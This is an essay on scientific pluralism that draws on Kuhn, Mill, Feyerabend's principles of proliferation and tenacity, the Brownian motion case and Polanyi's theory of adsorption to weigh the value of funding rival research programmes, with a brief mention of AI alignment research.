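# Scientific pluralism: keeping rival research programmes alive so that questions are not lost too early

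## What a field can lose when it settles on one approach

Scientific pluralism is the view that a field of research does better with several approaches at once than with one. The opposite view, monism, is that a field should work within one theory or approach at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) recounts how philosophers of science made pluralism an explicit programme in the second half of the twentieth century, largely because they were frustrated with attempts to bring all of science under one method or basic theory.

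Fields tend to converge on one approach. Once most researchers have joined it, students train in it, and questions that belonged to the other approaches go unasked. Often nothing is lost, but sometimes a field drops a question before anyone has found out whether it had an answer. Research funders have to decide how much to spend on reducing that risk. They currently face this decision in AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

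### Paradigms and Kuhn loss

The best-known account of how fields converge is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean an achievement, such as Newton's work on optics, that draws researchers away from competing schools and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. He also used the word more broadly for the theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares, which is the sense used here. Students learn from the same worked examples, so they seldom disagree later over fundamentals.

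Normal science is research that solves problems within a paradigm without questioning its foundations. Kuhn compared it to doing a jigsaw, because the solver assumes that a solution exists and that only a lack of ingenuity stands in the way. Working this way makes for fast progress, but the community also sets aside problems that do not fit the paradigm, including many that used to be standard. It calls them metaphysical, hands them to another discipline, or judges them too problematic to be worth the time.

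A field that settles on one approach can also lose researchers. In Kuhn's account, there are always some researchers who cling to the older view, and the profession then ignores their work. Jean-Antoine Nollet was the most influential student of electricity in continental Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Benjamin Franklin wrote that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

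A new paradigm may fail to explain something that its predecessor explained, which philosophers call a Kuhn loss. In Kuhn's own example, many eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals consisted of different earths combined with phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies gave off. They used this shared ingredient to explain why metals resemble one another so much more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry did away with phlogiston but offered no other explanation of the resemblance. Chemists adjusted their standards accordingly, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds.

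Kuhn thought that revolutions bring a net gain in problem-solving power. He later added, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, that a new theory must keep nearly all of the old one's ability to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some qualitative explanations. That would make Kuhn losses modest. But Kuhn also remarked that scientists are especially likely to overlook what a revolution has lost, because the winning side trains the next generation and sees its own victory as progress. If he was right, a field's own estimate of its losses may be too low.

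### When a loss is premature

A historian can find a Kuhn loss by comparing two theories, but must judge separately whether the field was wrong to accept it. We can call a loss premature when researchers drop a line of work before anyone has fairly tested its prospects. This can happen without a scientific revolution, for instance when a funder stops paying for an approach that never had many followers.

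When a field drops a question, it usually has good reason to. Nobody today investigates whether light travels faster in air or in water, because nineteenth-century experiments settled it. Nor does anyone ask what turns the crystalline spheres that were once thought to carry the planets, because there are no such spheres.

The awkward cases are questions that people stop working on without having answered them or shown them to be confused. One such question is what causes gravity. Many seventeenth-century physicists wanted to explain every effect by particles pushing on one another, but Newton's law of gravitation came with no such explanation. Newton and many of his successors worked hard to find one, but by the middle of the eighteenth century almost everyone had given up and treated attraction as a basic property of matter. Kuhn describes the question as "fruitfully abandoned" but insists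 that it was a legitimate one, and Einstein eventually explained gravitational attraction.

That loss was probably not premature. Able people had tried for decades with the tools they had, and the mathematics behind Einstein's answer did not yet exist. So the later revival of a question does not prove that anyone dropped it too soon. That depends on what researchers had already tried when they stopped, and what else they could have tried with reasonable effort. There is no agreed measure of a fair test, and the people best placed to judge usually work on the approach that won.

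### What it takes to keep a line of research

The cheapest way for a field to guard against losing questions too early is to keep the written record, meaning the papers and the data. For more money, it can keep people who have the skills, even if they spend most of their time on other work. The most expensive option is an active programme, with staff who train students and produce new results.

The written record may not be enough to preserve the questions of abandoned research programmes, and several reasons to doubt it come from Kuhn's history of electricity. If it were enough, there would be little reason to fund rival programmes, because libraries already keep that record.

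Authors leave out observations that seem irrelevant to them. Early writers on electricity reported that a rubbed glass rod attracts chaff, but almost none mentioned that the chaff then bounces off, because the bounce looked mechanical to them. Electrical repulsion later turned out to be fundamental, yet a reader who had only those books would hardly have known about it.

Some scientific knowledge is never written down. Kuhn cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that much of a scientist's success depends on "tacit knowledge", which people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. A published method may list every step of a delicate measurement but not explain how to sense when the apparatus is malfunctioning. Once the last person with that skill has retired, a newcomer has to work it out from scratch.

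Even a complete record is useful only to readers who know what to look for. Before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb's work, experimenters had tried to measure electrical attraction with pan balances. Their results were neither consistent nor simple, and nobody could use them. Only people who already knew a later theory could see what the measurements showed. Such readers may be scarce, since students of natural science learn mainly from current textbooks and have little reason to read the books of a defeated school.

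Chemists did, however, return to explaining the colour and other qualities of substances more than a century later. They did it with quantum mechanics, without any help from a surviving phlogiston school. We cannot tell from Kuhn's account whether such a school would have shortened the wait.

Keeping skilled people without a programme may be only a temporary compromise. People keep a skill by using it and pass it on by working alongside students, and few students will train for work that offers no jobs. After a generation, the field is likely to have only the written record left.

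### Working on a theory and believing it

An active programme needs people willing to work on it, but they don't have to believe in it. Philosophers distinguish pursuing a theory, which is working on it, from accepting it, which is believing it. Even an opponent's work can sometimes help a theory greatly. When Augustin Fresnel put forward his wave theory of light in the early nineteenth century, Siméon Poisson argued against it by working out that, if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a round disk, which seemed absurd. An experiment then showed the spot, and French resistance to the theory collapsed.

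Scientists accept a theory on the evidence so far, but whether to pursue it depends on what might come of the work and the time and resources it would take. Kuhn comes close to this distinction when he writes that scientists must choose between paradigms "less on past achievement than on future promise". New theories usually start out weak. Until Johannes Kepler improved it, Copernicus's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets scarcely better than Ptolemy's had. If every astronomer had waited for good evidence before working on it, nobody would have produced that evidence. Kuhn describes these early supporters as converts who act on faith, but to pursue a theory they need only think that it has some chance of being right and that the chance is worth a few years of work.

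The quarrel between pluralists and monists is mostly about pursuit. A pluralist does not need anyone to believe two contradictory theories, only that somebody works on each. A monist therefore can't win the argument just by showing that the leading theory has better evidence behind it. (The evidence still counts, because a theory that is very unlikely to be true is usually a poor investment.)

Pluralists also disagree about how long the rivals should last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's label "competitive" for the view that a community keeps several explanations under consideration until it can tell which one is right. Other pluralists think some subjects are so complex that they will always need more than one account.

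### From what science is to what it ought to be

Descriptive pluralism is the observation that science contains several approaches. Nuclear physicists, for example, use several models of the atomic nucleus, and climate scientists run many simulation models side by side. Normative pluralism is the claim that a field *ought* to have several approaches, and it does not follow from the observation. Scientists may keep several models because each serves a different purpose, or rival schools may simply be a sign that a field is young, which is roughly how Kuhn saw optics before Newton. Equally, if every science had a single approach, normative pluralism could still be true.

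Monists can also confuse how many approaches a field has with how many it should have. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley, read Kuhn's book in manuscript in 1961 and sent him long critical letters. In one letter, quoted at length in *Feyerabend’s humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy* (Bschir, 2024), he accused Kuhn of presenting an ideology under the cover of history. He thought a hidden preference for single paradigms had led Kuhn to describe classical physics as one paradigm when it was really a bundle of alternatives. Whether or not this is fair to Kuhn, it shows how a view about how many approaches physicists should have had could distort an account of how many they did have.

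### Mill's argument for letting opponents speak

A precursor of the normative arguments appears in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was writing about governments and public opinion. He argues by cases and draws most of his examples from religion and morals.

Mill first considers the case in which the opinion people want to silence is true. They will deny that it is, but they and their age are fallible, and by refusing it a hearing they decide the matter for everyone else. Mill calls this an assumption of infallibility. He then raises an objection: governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so why may they not suppress dangerous errors too? He replies that we may presume an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but not in order to prevent such attempts. We are entitled to act on our beliefs only because others are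 free to contradict them. Mill applies this even to Newton's physics, which people could not be so sure of if nobody were allowed to question it.

Mill calls the belief that truth will come out despite suppression a pleasant falsehood. He writes that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. But he thinks people tend to rediscover a truth until one of its reappearances falls in a lucky period and it survives. On this account, suppression mostly delays the truth, though the delay may last centuries.

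Mill argues that silencing an unpopular opinion does harm even if the opinion is false. People who never hear their beliefs contested no longer know the reasons for them, and come to hold them as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Mill accepts that students of geometry can understand the proofs without meeting anyone who denies the theorems, because in mathematics all the argument is on one side. But in the natural sciences some other explanation of the same facts is always possible, "some phlogiston instead of oxygen", and a chemist who cannot say why the other explanation fails does not understand the grounds for his own. Later in the chapter Mill adds the case he thought most common, in which each of the conflicting opinions holds part of the truth.

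Bschir counts Mill's *On Liberty* among the influences on Feyerabend. But later pluralists want more than Mill did, as Feyerabend does in his principle of proliferation and the case of Brownian motion, and Hasok Chang does in his active normative pluralism and the recovery of forgotten experiments. Mill concludes that nobody may silence a dissenter. Letting a dissenter speak requires very little from everyone else, whereas a research programme needs salaries and equipment for years. A committee that turns down a grant application has not silenced anybody, and the mere possibility that the majority is wrong does not entitle every minority to research funding. Mill did recognise that people can be punished financially for their opinions, and wrote that they might as well be in jail as shut out from earning their bread, but he was objecting to the punishment of opinion.

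Every researcher who works on a rival programme is one fewer on the leading approach, which most of the field considers more promising, perhaps rightly. So a pluralist who wants to fund the rival has to show that the money would do more good there than elsewhere.

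## Feyerabend's principle of proliferation and the case of Brownian motion

Feyerabend thought that scientists sometimes cannot test a theory properly until somebody has developed a competitor. If he was right, part of what a funder spends on a rival also goes towards testing the leading theory, so even people who care only about the leading theory have a reason to fund rivals.

In *Against Method* (1975), Feyerabend advises scientists to "introduce and elaborate hypotheses which are inconsistent with well-established theories", a rule known as the principle of proliferation. He thinks they should do so even when the established theory has strong evidence and nobody has found anything wrong with it.

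Feyerabend's argument for the principle of proliferation predates *Against Method* and starts with his *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, it remained the centrepiece of his philosophy of science through the last edition of *Against Method* in 1993. His reasons for wanting rival theories changed a good deal over that time.

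### The demand that new theories agree with old ones

In 1962 Feyerabend attacked a requirement he found in the standard philosophical accounts of explanation. Ernest Nagel, and Carl Hempel with Paul Oppenheim, held that a new theory explains or absorbs an older one only if the older laws follow from it logically. Since a consistent theory cannot imply something that contradicts it, these accounts require a new theory to agree with the successful theories already in its field. Feyerabend later called this requirement the consistency condition.

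Some of the best-known advances in physics break the condition. Under Galileo's law of free fall, bodies near the earth gain speed at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, the earth's pull grows stronger as a body comes closer, so the rate increases very slightly on the way down. Galileo could not have measured the difference, but the two theories contradict each other, and a physicist who applied the condition strictly would have had to reject Newton's.

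Feyerabend asks us to imagine an old theory that has passed every test so far and a new one that makes the same predictions about everything observed but different predictions elsewhere. Every observation that supports the old theory therefore supports the new one equally well. The consistency condition still excludes the new theory before anyone has tested it, only because "the theory which is retained was there first". Feyerabend adds that criteria such as simplicity and generality do not usually justify keeping the old theory, because they tend to favour more general and coherent theories, which often contradict the narrower laws they replace.

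This is a good argument against treating a theory's age as evidence for it, but it doesn't by itself justify spending years on a newer one, because countless theories fit any given set of observations and most of them are worthless. Feyerabend also needed to show that a rival can supply something scientists could not get from the leading theory alone, and for this he turned to the physics of heat.

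### Why a jiggling particle conflicts with the second law

Phenomenological thermodynamics is the nineteenth-century science of heat. It deals with measurable quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and leaves open what matter consists of. Its first law is that energy is never created or destroyed, and its second is that the total entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

A body at absolute temperature T that takes in an amount of heat Q gains entropy Q/T, and a body that gives off the same heat loses Q/T. When heat passes from hot tea to a cool room, the room gains more entropy than the tea loses because the room's T is smaller, so the total entropy rises, as the law requires.

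A ship that drew heat from the sea and turned all of it into motion would obey the first law, since it would create no energy. But it would break the second law, because the sea would lose entropy Q/T when it gave up heat Q at temperature T, and nothing else would gain entropy to compensate. Physicists call such a device a perpetual motion machine of the second kind.

In 1828 the botanist Robert Brown published observations of microscopic particles suspended in liquid, which jiggle without ever coming to rest. Friction with the liquid ought to stop them, turning their motion into heat. Since they keep going, something must be giving them energy. If the vessel has an even temperature and nothing outside acts on it, that energy can only come from the heat of the liquid. Each time a particle speeds up, a little heat turns into motion and the entropy goes down, as would happen on a larger scale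 with the ship.

Feyerabend explains why it is difficult to show directly that the heat of the liquid drives the particle. An experimenter would need to follow the particle's exact motion to work out both the changes in its kinetic energy and the energy it uses to push through the liquid. The experimenter would also need to measure the heat passing in and out of the surrounding liquid, and then show that the two amounts of energy match.

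Nobody could do this. On the modern theory, a particle at room temperature has an average kinetic energy of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Losing that much heat would cool a cubic millimetre of water by roughly a billionth of a billionth of a degree. *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, Sirtes and Oberheim's defence of Feyerabend's account, quotes the physicist Marian von Smoluchowski, who in 1912 still considered it hopeless to detect such energy fluctuations by measuring heat.

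Defenders of thermodynamics could therefore explain Brownian motion in several ways. Sigmund Exner suggested that heat or light set up small currents in the liquid that carried the particles along. Others proposed surface tension or electrical forces. None of these explanations contradicts the second law, so for decades physicists could observe the motion without having to treat it as a refutation of that law.

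### How kinetic theory made the conflict testable

In the rival kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and temperature reflects the average energy of that motion. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had worked out the theory for gases by the 1860s. In a liquid, molecules strike a suspended particle from every side. The impacts nearly cancel on a large object but not on a microscopic one, so a microscopic particle lurches one way and then another for as long as the molecules keep moving.

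If this is right, the second law is only a statistical rule. Entropy almost never falls noticeably in a cup of tea, but it goes up and down all the time in a system the size of a Brownian particle.

Albert Einstein used the theory in 1905 to calculate how far such a particle should wander. In modern notation, its mean squared displacement in one direction after a time t is 2Dt, where D = kT/(6πηa). T is again the temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid, a the radius of the particle, and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy per molecule. A particle watched for four times as long should typically get only twice as far from its starting point.

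An experimenter can determine all of these quantities. With the kinetic theory, experimenters no longer had to attempt the hopeless task of tracking every twist in the particle's path or measuring any heat. They could record where the particle was at the start and end of an interval, and repeat this many times.

Einstein said beforehand that if the predicted movement occurred, classical thermodynamics could not be exactly true even of bodies visible under a microscope, and that if it did not occur, this would count heavily against the kinetic theory. Jean Perrin's measurements between 1908 and 1911 agreed with the prediction. The "energeticists", who held that energy, not atoms, was fundamental, gradually gave way, and Sirtes and Oberheim report that even the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, one of their leaders, was convinced. Perrin had refuted the classical law as an exact and universal principle,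 but textbooks still teach it for systems large enough for the fluctuations not to matter, which covers nearly all of its practical uses.

Perrin's result also addressed the possibility that the motion had an outside cause. Exner's currents might have made particles jiggle, but there was no reason to expect them to do so by the exact amount that Einstein had derived from molecular motion. Once Perrin's measurements matched that amount, heat was by far the most credible source of the energy.

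### Facts that need a rival

Brownian motion itself was never hidden, since anyone with a good microscope could see it. What physicists lacked was a way to establish that it contradicted the second law, and they got one from a theory that the consistency condition would have excluded from the start. (It was well known that the statistical account of entropy clashed with the classical one.)

Feyerabend drew from this the general claim that some facts can refute an accepted theory only after someone has developed an alternative to it. "How to Be a Good Empiricist" (1963), a simplified summary of his earlier work, restates the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected there what he called the autonomy principle, the assumption that the facts relevant to a theory are available whether or not anyone considers alternatives to it. If that assumption is false, careful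 experiment may not reveal all the faults of a field's only theory, which may then look flawless partly because it has no competitors.

Feyerabend claims that without the kinetic theory, the same observations of Brownian particles would have proved nothing against thermodynamics. This is a stronger claim than that rival theories give scientists ideas for experiments. Hardly anyone denies that, and scientists can also get such ideas from a new instrument or a chance remark.

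Feyerabend took the Brownian example from the physicist David Bohm, and he used it with a dispute of his own time in mind. In the 1950s Bohm was defending an unorthodox version of quantum theory in which unseen processes at a deeper level produce the apparent randomness. Critics objected that nobody could test for such processes. Bohm and his colleague Jean-Pierre Vigier replied that nobody could test for atoms either, until Einstein found a way. Feyerabend warned that if most physicists insisted on agreement with the existing quantum theory, they might protect it from refutation for ever.

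One successful case does not show how often a rival theory exposes a hidden fault in an accepted one. Sirtes and Oberheim conclude from the Brownian motion case that scientists should proliferate theories even when the accepted ones face no serious difficulty, because we cannot know what we are missing. But this reason applies equally to every theory nobody has yet thought of. A funder would want to know how many rivals produced nothing for each one that exposed a hidden fault, and Feyerabend did not count them.

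### Did physicists really need the kinetic theory?

Some philosophers doubt that the case shows even what Feyerabend said it did. Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, argued that the real difficulty was to justify a correct description of the motion. He argued that this did not require an alternative theory, and that nobody at the time thought it did. In his view, physicists could refute thermodynamics directly.

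Laymon relied on experiments that the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy carried out from 1888 onwards. Gouy examined possible outside influences on the particles and found that the motion did not vary with any of them. He concluded that the motion arose within a closed system, where by the second law of thermodynamics the particles should have come to rest. He reasoned by elimination, apparently without any premise about atoms.

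Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, replied that Gouy had not refuted the second law, since the energy might have come from a then-unknown source. This was a serious possibility in 1888. Sirtes and Oberheim point out that physicists did not discover X-rays until 1895, so Gouy can hardly have checked for every kind of radiation. Couvalis went further and argued that nobody could have refuted the law without first confirming the striking predictions of some rival.

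Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy was a fervent atomist, and they take this to show that his conclusion depended on the rival theory after all. This is less persuasive. Gouy's belief in atoms may explain why he ran the experiments and trusted the result, but an argument does not depend on a theory merely because its author believes the theory.

Their account of how other physicists reacted is better supported. Exner's theory of currents remained the most widely accepted explanation after Gouy's work. In 1904, sixteen years after the first experiments, Henri Poincaré presented Gouy's results to a congress in St Louis and said that nothing yet proved that the principles of thermodynamics would not survive intact. Within about seven years, Einstein and Perrin had largely settled the matter.

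The direct route had cast doubt on the second law but had not overturned it. It is hard to say whether more experiments like Gouy's would eventually have overturned it, and Couvalis's claim that they could not have is too strong to rest on a single episode. Laymon allows that a successful rival can support the description of an experiment that refutes the older theory, so both sides can agree that the kinetic theory helped.

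This weaker version may be enough for someone deciding what to fund, since a rival can be worth its cost if it makes a test quicker or more convincing, even when it isn't strictly necessary. But the funder then also has to ask whether the same money would have bought a better test another way, for instance by paying for more of Gouy's experiments.

### Tenacity

The kinetic theory was useful in 1905 because people had been working on it for some forty years. If scientists were required only to invent alternatives, and could drop each one at the first setback, they would seldom produce anything so well developed. Feyerabend therefore paired proliferation with a second rule, which he called the principle of tenacity.

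Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), defines tenacity as choosing the theory that promises the most fruitful results and sticking to it despite considerable difficulties. One of his reasons for tenacity is that theories can improve, and may come to explain the evidence that first counted against them. Another is that experimental results are unreliable. When D. C. Miller repeated a famous experiment on the speed of light and got an anomalous result, nobody explained it satisfactorily for about twenty-five years.

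Feyerabend's most interesting reason for keeping a theory that observations contradict is that scientists never test a theory on its own. Astronomers in Copernicus's time had to make assumptions about the atmosphere and about how objects behave on a moving body to check whether the earth moves. Later astronomers also had to make assumptions about how telescopes affect what people see. These auxiliary subjects develop at their own pace, so an observation may contradict a new theory only because one of them is still underdeveloped. Giving up the theory would then be a mistake.

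If the principle of tenacity lets scientists keep a theory whatever the observations, it is unclear how they could ever have grounds for abandoning it. Feyerabend answers that a rival theory can give them a reason to switch that facts alone could not, by making the old theory's difficulties more glaring and offering a way to solve them. Oliveira (2021), in *The Cosmological Divergent Proliferation in Feyerabend’s Pluralism*, treats tenacity and proliferation as two aspects of the same idea. On his reading, Feyerabend wants scientists to suspend a defeated theory instead of discarding it, so that they can improve it and use it for comparison later.

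But Feyerabend sets no limit on how long a theory should be kept alive. The kinetic theory took four decades to produce its test of the second law, and many other theories have produced nothing in that time. A funder who follows the principle of tenacity cannot tell them apart in advance. A later section discusses Imre Lakatos's attempt to say when a programme has had long enough.

### Which rivals, and how many

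The kinetic theory was also an unusually strong competitor. Before anyone applied it to Brownian motion, it had explained the pressure and diffusion of gases. One might therefore accept everything Feyerabend says about the case and still think it justifies keeping only a few well-developed rivals.

In 1962 Feyerabend seems to have wanted little more than that. He writes that scientists should test theories within a set of "partly overlapping, factually adequate, but mutually inconsistent theories". Rivals must cover some of the same things as the leading theory, or their predictions can't conflict with it, and they must fit the known facts in their domain about as well. Few theories meet both requirements at any one time. New ideas usually don't, which is why scientists need tenacity to develop them, so Feyerabend's set must draw on a larger pool of less developed candidates.

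Feyerabend later dropped the restriction, and by 1970 he wanted science to leave room for "even the most outlandish product of the human brain". *Feyerabend’s Theoretical Pluralism* (2021), a chapter in Karim Bschir and Jamie Shaw's collection *Interpreting Feyerabend*, defends the value of theories that are apparently false and unsuccessful. Such a theory can draw attention to facts that nobody had noticed, and some facts may be undetectable without it. Supporters of the accepted theory must then either adopt the rival or develop their own theory to cover the new facts. Both responses benefit science, even if the rival later turns out to be wrong.

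This is a fair answer to anyone who would fund only theories that are probably true, but it is less help in deciding how many to fund. A new rival adds a test only if its predictions differ from those of the leading theory and the existing rivals, which presumably happens less often as the number of rivals grows. Mistaken challenges can also do damage. Lord Kelvin miscalculated how long the earth had taken to cool, which led Charles Darwin to make unnecessary changes to his theory of evolution.

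So the argument from testing supports having some rival theories, including some that are probably false, but only while they are likely to lead to new tests. It does not justify an unlimited number, and it gives a funder no reason to support a theory too vague to yield predictions.

### From testing theories to human freedom

Feyerabend's case for unlimited proliferation gradually came to depend on a different kind of argument. In "Problems of Empiricism" (1965) he described knowledge as an "ever increasing ocean of alternatives", in which competition forces each view to become more articulate and all of them help to develop our mental faculties. Proliferation, on this account, already benefits people as well as theories. In "Reply to Criticism", published the same year, he tried to clarify his views for three philosophical critics, J. J. C. Smart, Wilfrid Sellars and Hilary Putnam.

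In December 1967 Feyerabend broke with the school of Karl Popper, under whom he had studied. Popper thought science advances when scientists make bold conjectures and try hard to refute them, and Feyerabend had spent years trying to improve on this account. He now decided that every rule of method, including Popper's, holds only within limits. Soon afterwards he read Mill's *On Liberty*. Tsou argues in *Feyerabend’s Realism and Expansion of Pluralism in the 1970s* that Mill's influence helps explain why Feyerabend extended his pluralism from science to society in about 1970. Other scholars date this change to around 1978.

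In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend defends proliferation and tenacity as good for science, then asks whether science is good for people. He proposes that the highest value is the happiness and full development of the individual. Proliferation lets people follow their own inclinations, and tenacity encourages them to develop their ideas instead of giving them up under pressure. He calls it a "happy coincidence" that the methods that advance science also suit this ideal.

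Most readers have met these ideas, and the slogan "anything goes", in *Against Method*. Feyerabend argues there that for any rule of method, however sensible, there are circumstances in which scientists do better to break it. He can offer only "anything goes" to someone who insists on a principle that holds in every situation. This claim about the limits of rules does not imply that all theories are equally good or that a funder should choose among them at random. In an introduction he added to the third edition, Feyerabend wrote that his main motive for the book had been humanitarian, not intellectual.

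Freedom and a supply of rival theories coincide less reliably than Feyerabend suggests. People free to follow their inclinations may all choose the fashionable theory, leaving it without rivals. Conversely, a field might get excellent rivals by assigning people to theories they find dull. Like Mill's argument, the argument from freedom gives funders little reason to pay for unpopular research. Feyerabend does reject one common excuse for refusing a grant, that the applicant's procedure is "non-scientific", because he thinks the successes of science have no common procedure that could serve as a test.

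### Better tests and a store of ideas

Besides freedom, Feyerabend describes two benefits of keeping rival theories, though he seldom separates them. Rivals make for better tests of the leading theory, as in the Brownian case, and they preserve ideas and questions that researchers may want again.

Feyerabend discusses the second benefit in the fourth chapter of *Against Method*, where he claims that no idea is too ancient or absurd to improve our knowledge. In a 1981 passage that Tsou quotes, he wrote that scientists need not invent their alternatives, because they can take them from older traditions that were "pushed aside by overly eager inventors of New Things".

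Feyerabend also proposed an explanation for how a field comes to need an alternative theory. When one point of view lasts a long time, he wrote in 1962, people settle on standard instruments, interpretations and vocabulary. They explain away results that don't fit, or put them aside for later. Eventually they find it hard even to imagine an alternative, partly because nobody has developed one for so long. His main example is the belief in witchcraft, which is hardly a typical scientific theory, but the process he describes resembles the one by which Kuhn thought scientists lose sight of old problems.

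Only the store-of-ideas argument bears directly on lost questions. The argument from testing treats the rival as a means of finding out whether the leading theory is correct. Once Perrin had his measurements, that argument gave no further reason to keep either side going. It also gives no reason to preserve a question that arises only within the rival, unless the answer bears on the leading theory. A test that refutes the leading theory can reopen questions that theory had displaced, but only as a by-product.

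The benefits also require different amounts of work. Better tests require an active programme, with people who can derive new predictions and others who can check them. Keeping a store of ideas might require much less. Greek philosophers proposed atoms more than two thousand years before Einstein, and for most of that time the idea survived without anything like a modern research programme. Books can preserve an idea as simple as the atom for many centuries, though they may not preserve the tacit skills of a working laboratory.

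A funder with one grant to give might have to choose between testing the leading theory and preserving questions that could be lost. The best rival for testing the theory covers some of the same phenomena but predicts a different measurable result. A programme that studies questions the leading theory does not address is of little use as a test, but its questions are the ones most likely to disappear if it closes.

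## The case for concentration: Kuhn, Polanyi and the theory of adsorption

Feyerabend's case for rival programmes takes little account of what a field gains by concentrating its people and money on one. Kuhn thought the gain was very large. In his 1959 lecture "The Essential Tension", quoted in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn* (Gillies, 2023), he granted that people can do science without firm agreement, as they do philosophy or art. But he thought they would not then produce "the pattern of rapid consequential scientific advance" of recent centuries.

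Kuhn gave the lecture at a conference on how to identify creative scientists, where people tended to picture such a scientist as someone who produces unusual ideas. He replied that nearly all scientific work takes place inside a tradition, and that this same work eventually breaks traditions. He developed the argument in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963) and in *Structure*.

### What agreement makes possible

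People who agree on the foundations of their subject do not have to keep arguing for them. Before about 1700, students of light belonged to several schools, and Kuhn says each writer had to build the subject anew. They spent much of their effort answering one another. Once researchers shared a theory, they could leave the first principles to textbooks and start from where those ended.

Agreement also makes very detailed work and expensive instruments worthwhile. One of Kuhn's examples is the huge detector that physicists built to find the neutrino, a particle that passes through almost everything. They had inferred its existence from their theory of radioactive decay. Anyone who doubted the theory would have had little reason to spend years on such a machine, and without the theory nobody would have known what to build.

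Detailed work also produces precise expectations, which scientists need to notice when something is wrong. Gillies thinks Kuhn's most convincing example is astronomy between about 1700 and 1900, when nearly all astronomers worked within Newton's mechanics. They calculated the planets' orbits so carefully that they could see Uranus straying slightly from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that place. He later found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The difference is 43 seconds of arc a century, or about a hundredth of a degree, and nobody could have detected it without first calculating the pull of the other planets.

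Kuhn concluded that normal science leads to its own replacement. However successful a paradigm is, scientists working within it will eventually find anomalies they cannot explain, and those anomalies will be well documented because so many able people have tried to remove them. In the 1963 essay he called scientists' commitment to a paradigm "dogma". He admitted that it makes them resist new ideas, but thought it also makes them very good at detecting trouble.

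A field that gave up its theory at the first misfit would often be reacting to somebody's mistake. In the 1740s the mathematician Alexis Clairaut found that the moon's apogee, the point in its orbit farthest from the earth, moves twice as fast as Newton's theory seemed to imply. He proposed adding a term to the law of gravity, but his calculation turned out to be wrong. Gillies takes this example from Lakatos, who used it against Kuhn because a leading scientist of the day was evidently ready to alter the paradigm. But it also supports Kuhn, because if astronomers had followed Clairaut, they would have abandoned a good law over a mathematical error.

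### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

Consolidation looks less attractive when the accepted view is mistaken. Michael Polanyi, whose idea of tacit knowledge Kuhn borrowed, experienced this as a young chemist, but he later defended scientific authority in terms much like Kuhn's. Jacobs (2006), in *Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn*, argues that Polanyi probably influenced *Structure*.

In adsorption, gas molecules stick to the surface of a solid, which is how the charcoal in a gas mask works. Chemists measure how much gas a solid takes up at different pressures and a fixed temperature. A theory of adsorption should predict these amounts.

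Polanyi proposed his theory between 1914 and 1916, while he was still in Hungary. He assumed that a solid attracts gas molecules from some distance away, beyond the first layer of molecules on its surface. The gas therefore gets denser towards the surface, much as air is densest near the ground, and close enough in it condenses into a film of liquid. Let p be the pressure of the gas far from the surface and p₀ the pressure at which it would ordinarily condense at that temperature. The outer edge of the film then lies where the attraction has done an amount of work

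ε = RT ln(p₀/p)

on each mole of gas, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature.

Polanyi's boldest assumption was that ε depends only on the volume of the film and not on the temperature. A chemist who has measured the uptake at one temperature can then calculate it for others. Suppose a piece of charcoal at 300 kelvin holds a certain volume of liquid when the gas is at 10 per cent of its condensing pressure. If ε is the same at 250 kelvin, the charcoal will hold that volume at about 6 per cent of the condensing pressure. Polanyi found that measurements agreed well with such predictions.

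Irving Langmuir, an American chemist, had meanwhile developed a very different theory, which Polanyi had not heard of when he worked out his own. Langmuir pictured the surface as a set of sites that can each bind one molecule. In his theory, the binding force hardly reaches beyond that molecule, so the gas forms a layer one molecule thick and uptake stops when the sites are full.

Langmuir's theory fitted the physics of the time. Physicists believed that atoms attract one another through electrical forces. The first layer of molecules should screen the others from these forces, so Polanyi's thick film should not have existed.

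Polanyi moved to Germany after the First World War and presented his theory at Fritz Haber's institute in Berlin, where Haber and Albert Einstein both rejected it. By Polanyi's account, they thought he had ignored what was known about the structure of matter, and his career barely survived. He collected more evidence, but it made little impression on people who were sure something must be wrong with it.

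In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that neutral atoms attract one another even if they have no permanent electrical imbalance. Brief shifts in the electrons of one atom induce matching shifts in its neighbour, and the molecules in between do little to screen the resulting force. London and Polanyi applied this to adsorption the same year and removed the main objection to Polanyi's theory, although most chemists took much longer to accept it. Chemists now use both approaches, Langmuir's mainly where molecules bond chemically to a surface and theories developed from Polanyi's for porous solids such as activated charcoal.

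### Why Polanyi defended the people who had rejected him

In *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, Polanyi (1963) defended his critics rather than drawing a pluralist moral from this. He argued that they had done what scientists must do. Researchers can work together only if they share a view of what nature is like, and they can keep that view only if they presume that evidence against it is mistaken, as it usually is. They will sometimes reject a good theory as a result, and Polanyi thought they had to accept that risk.

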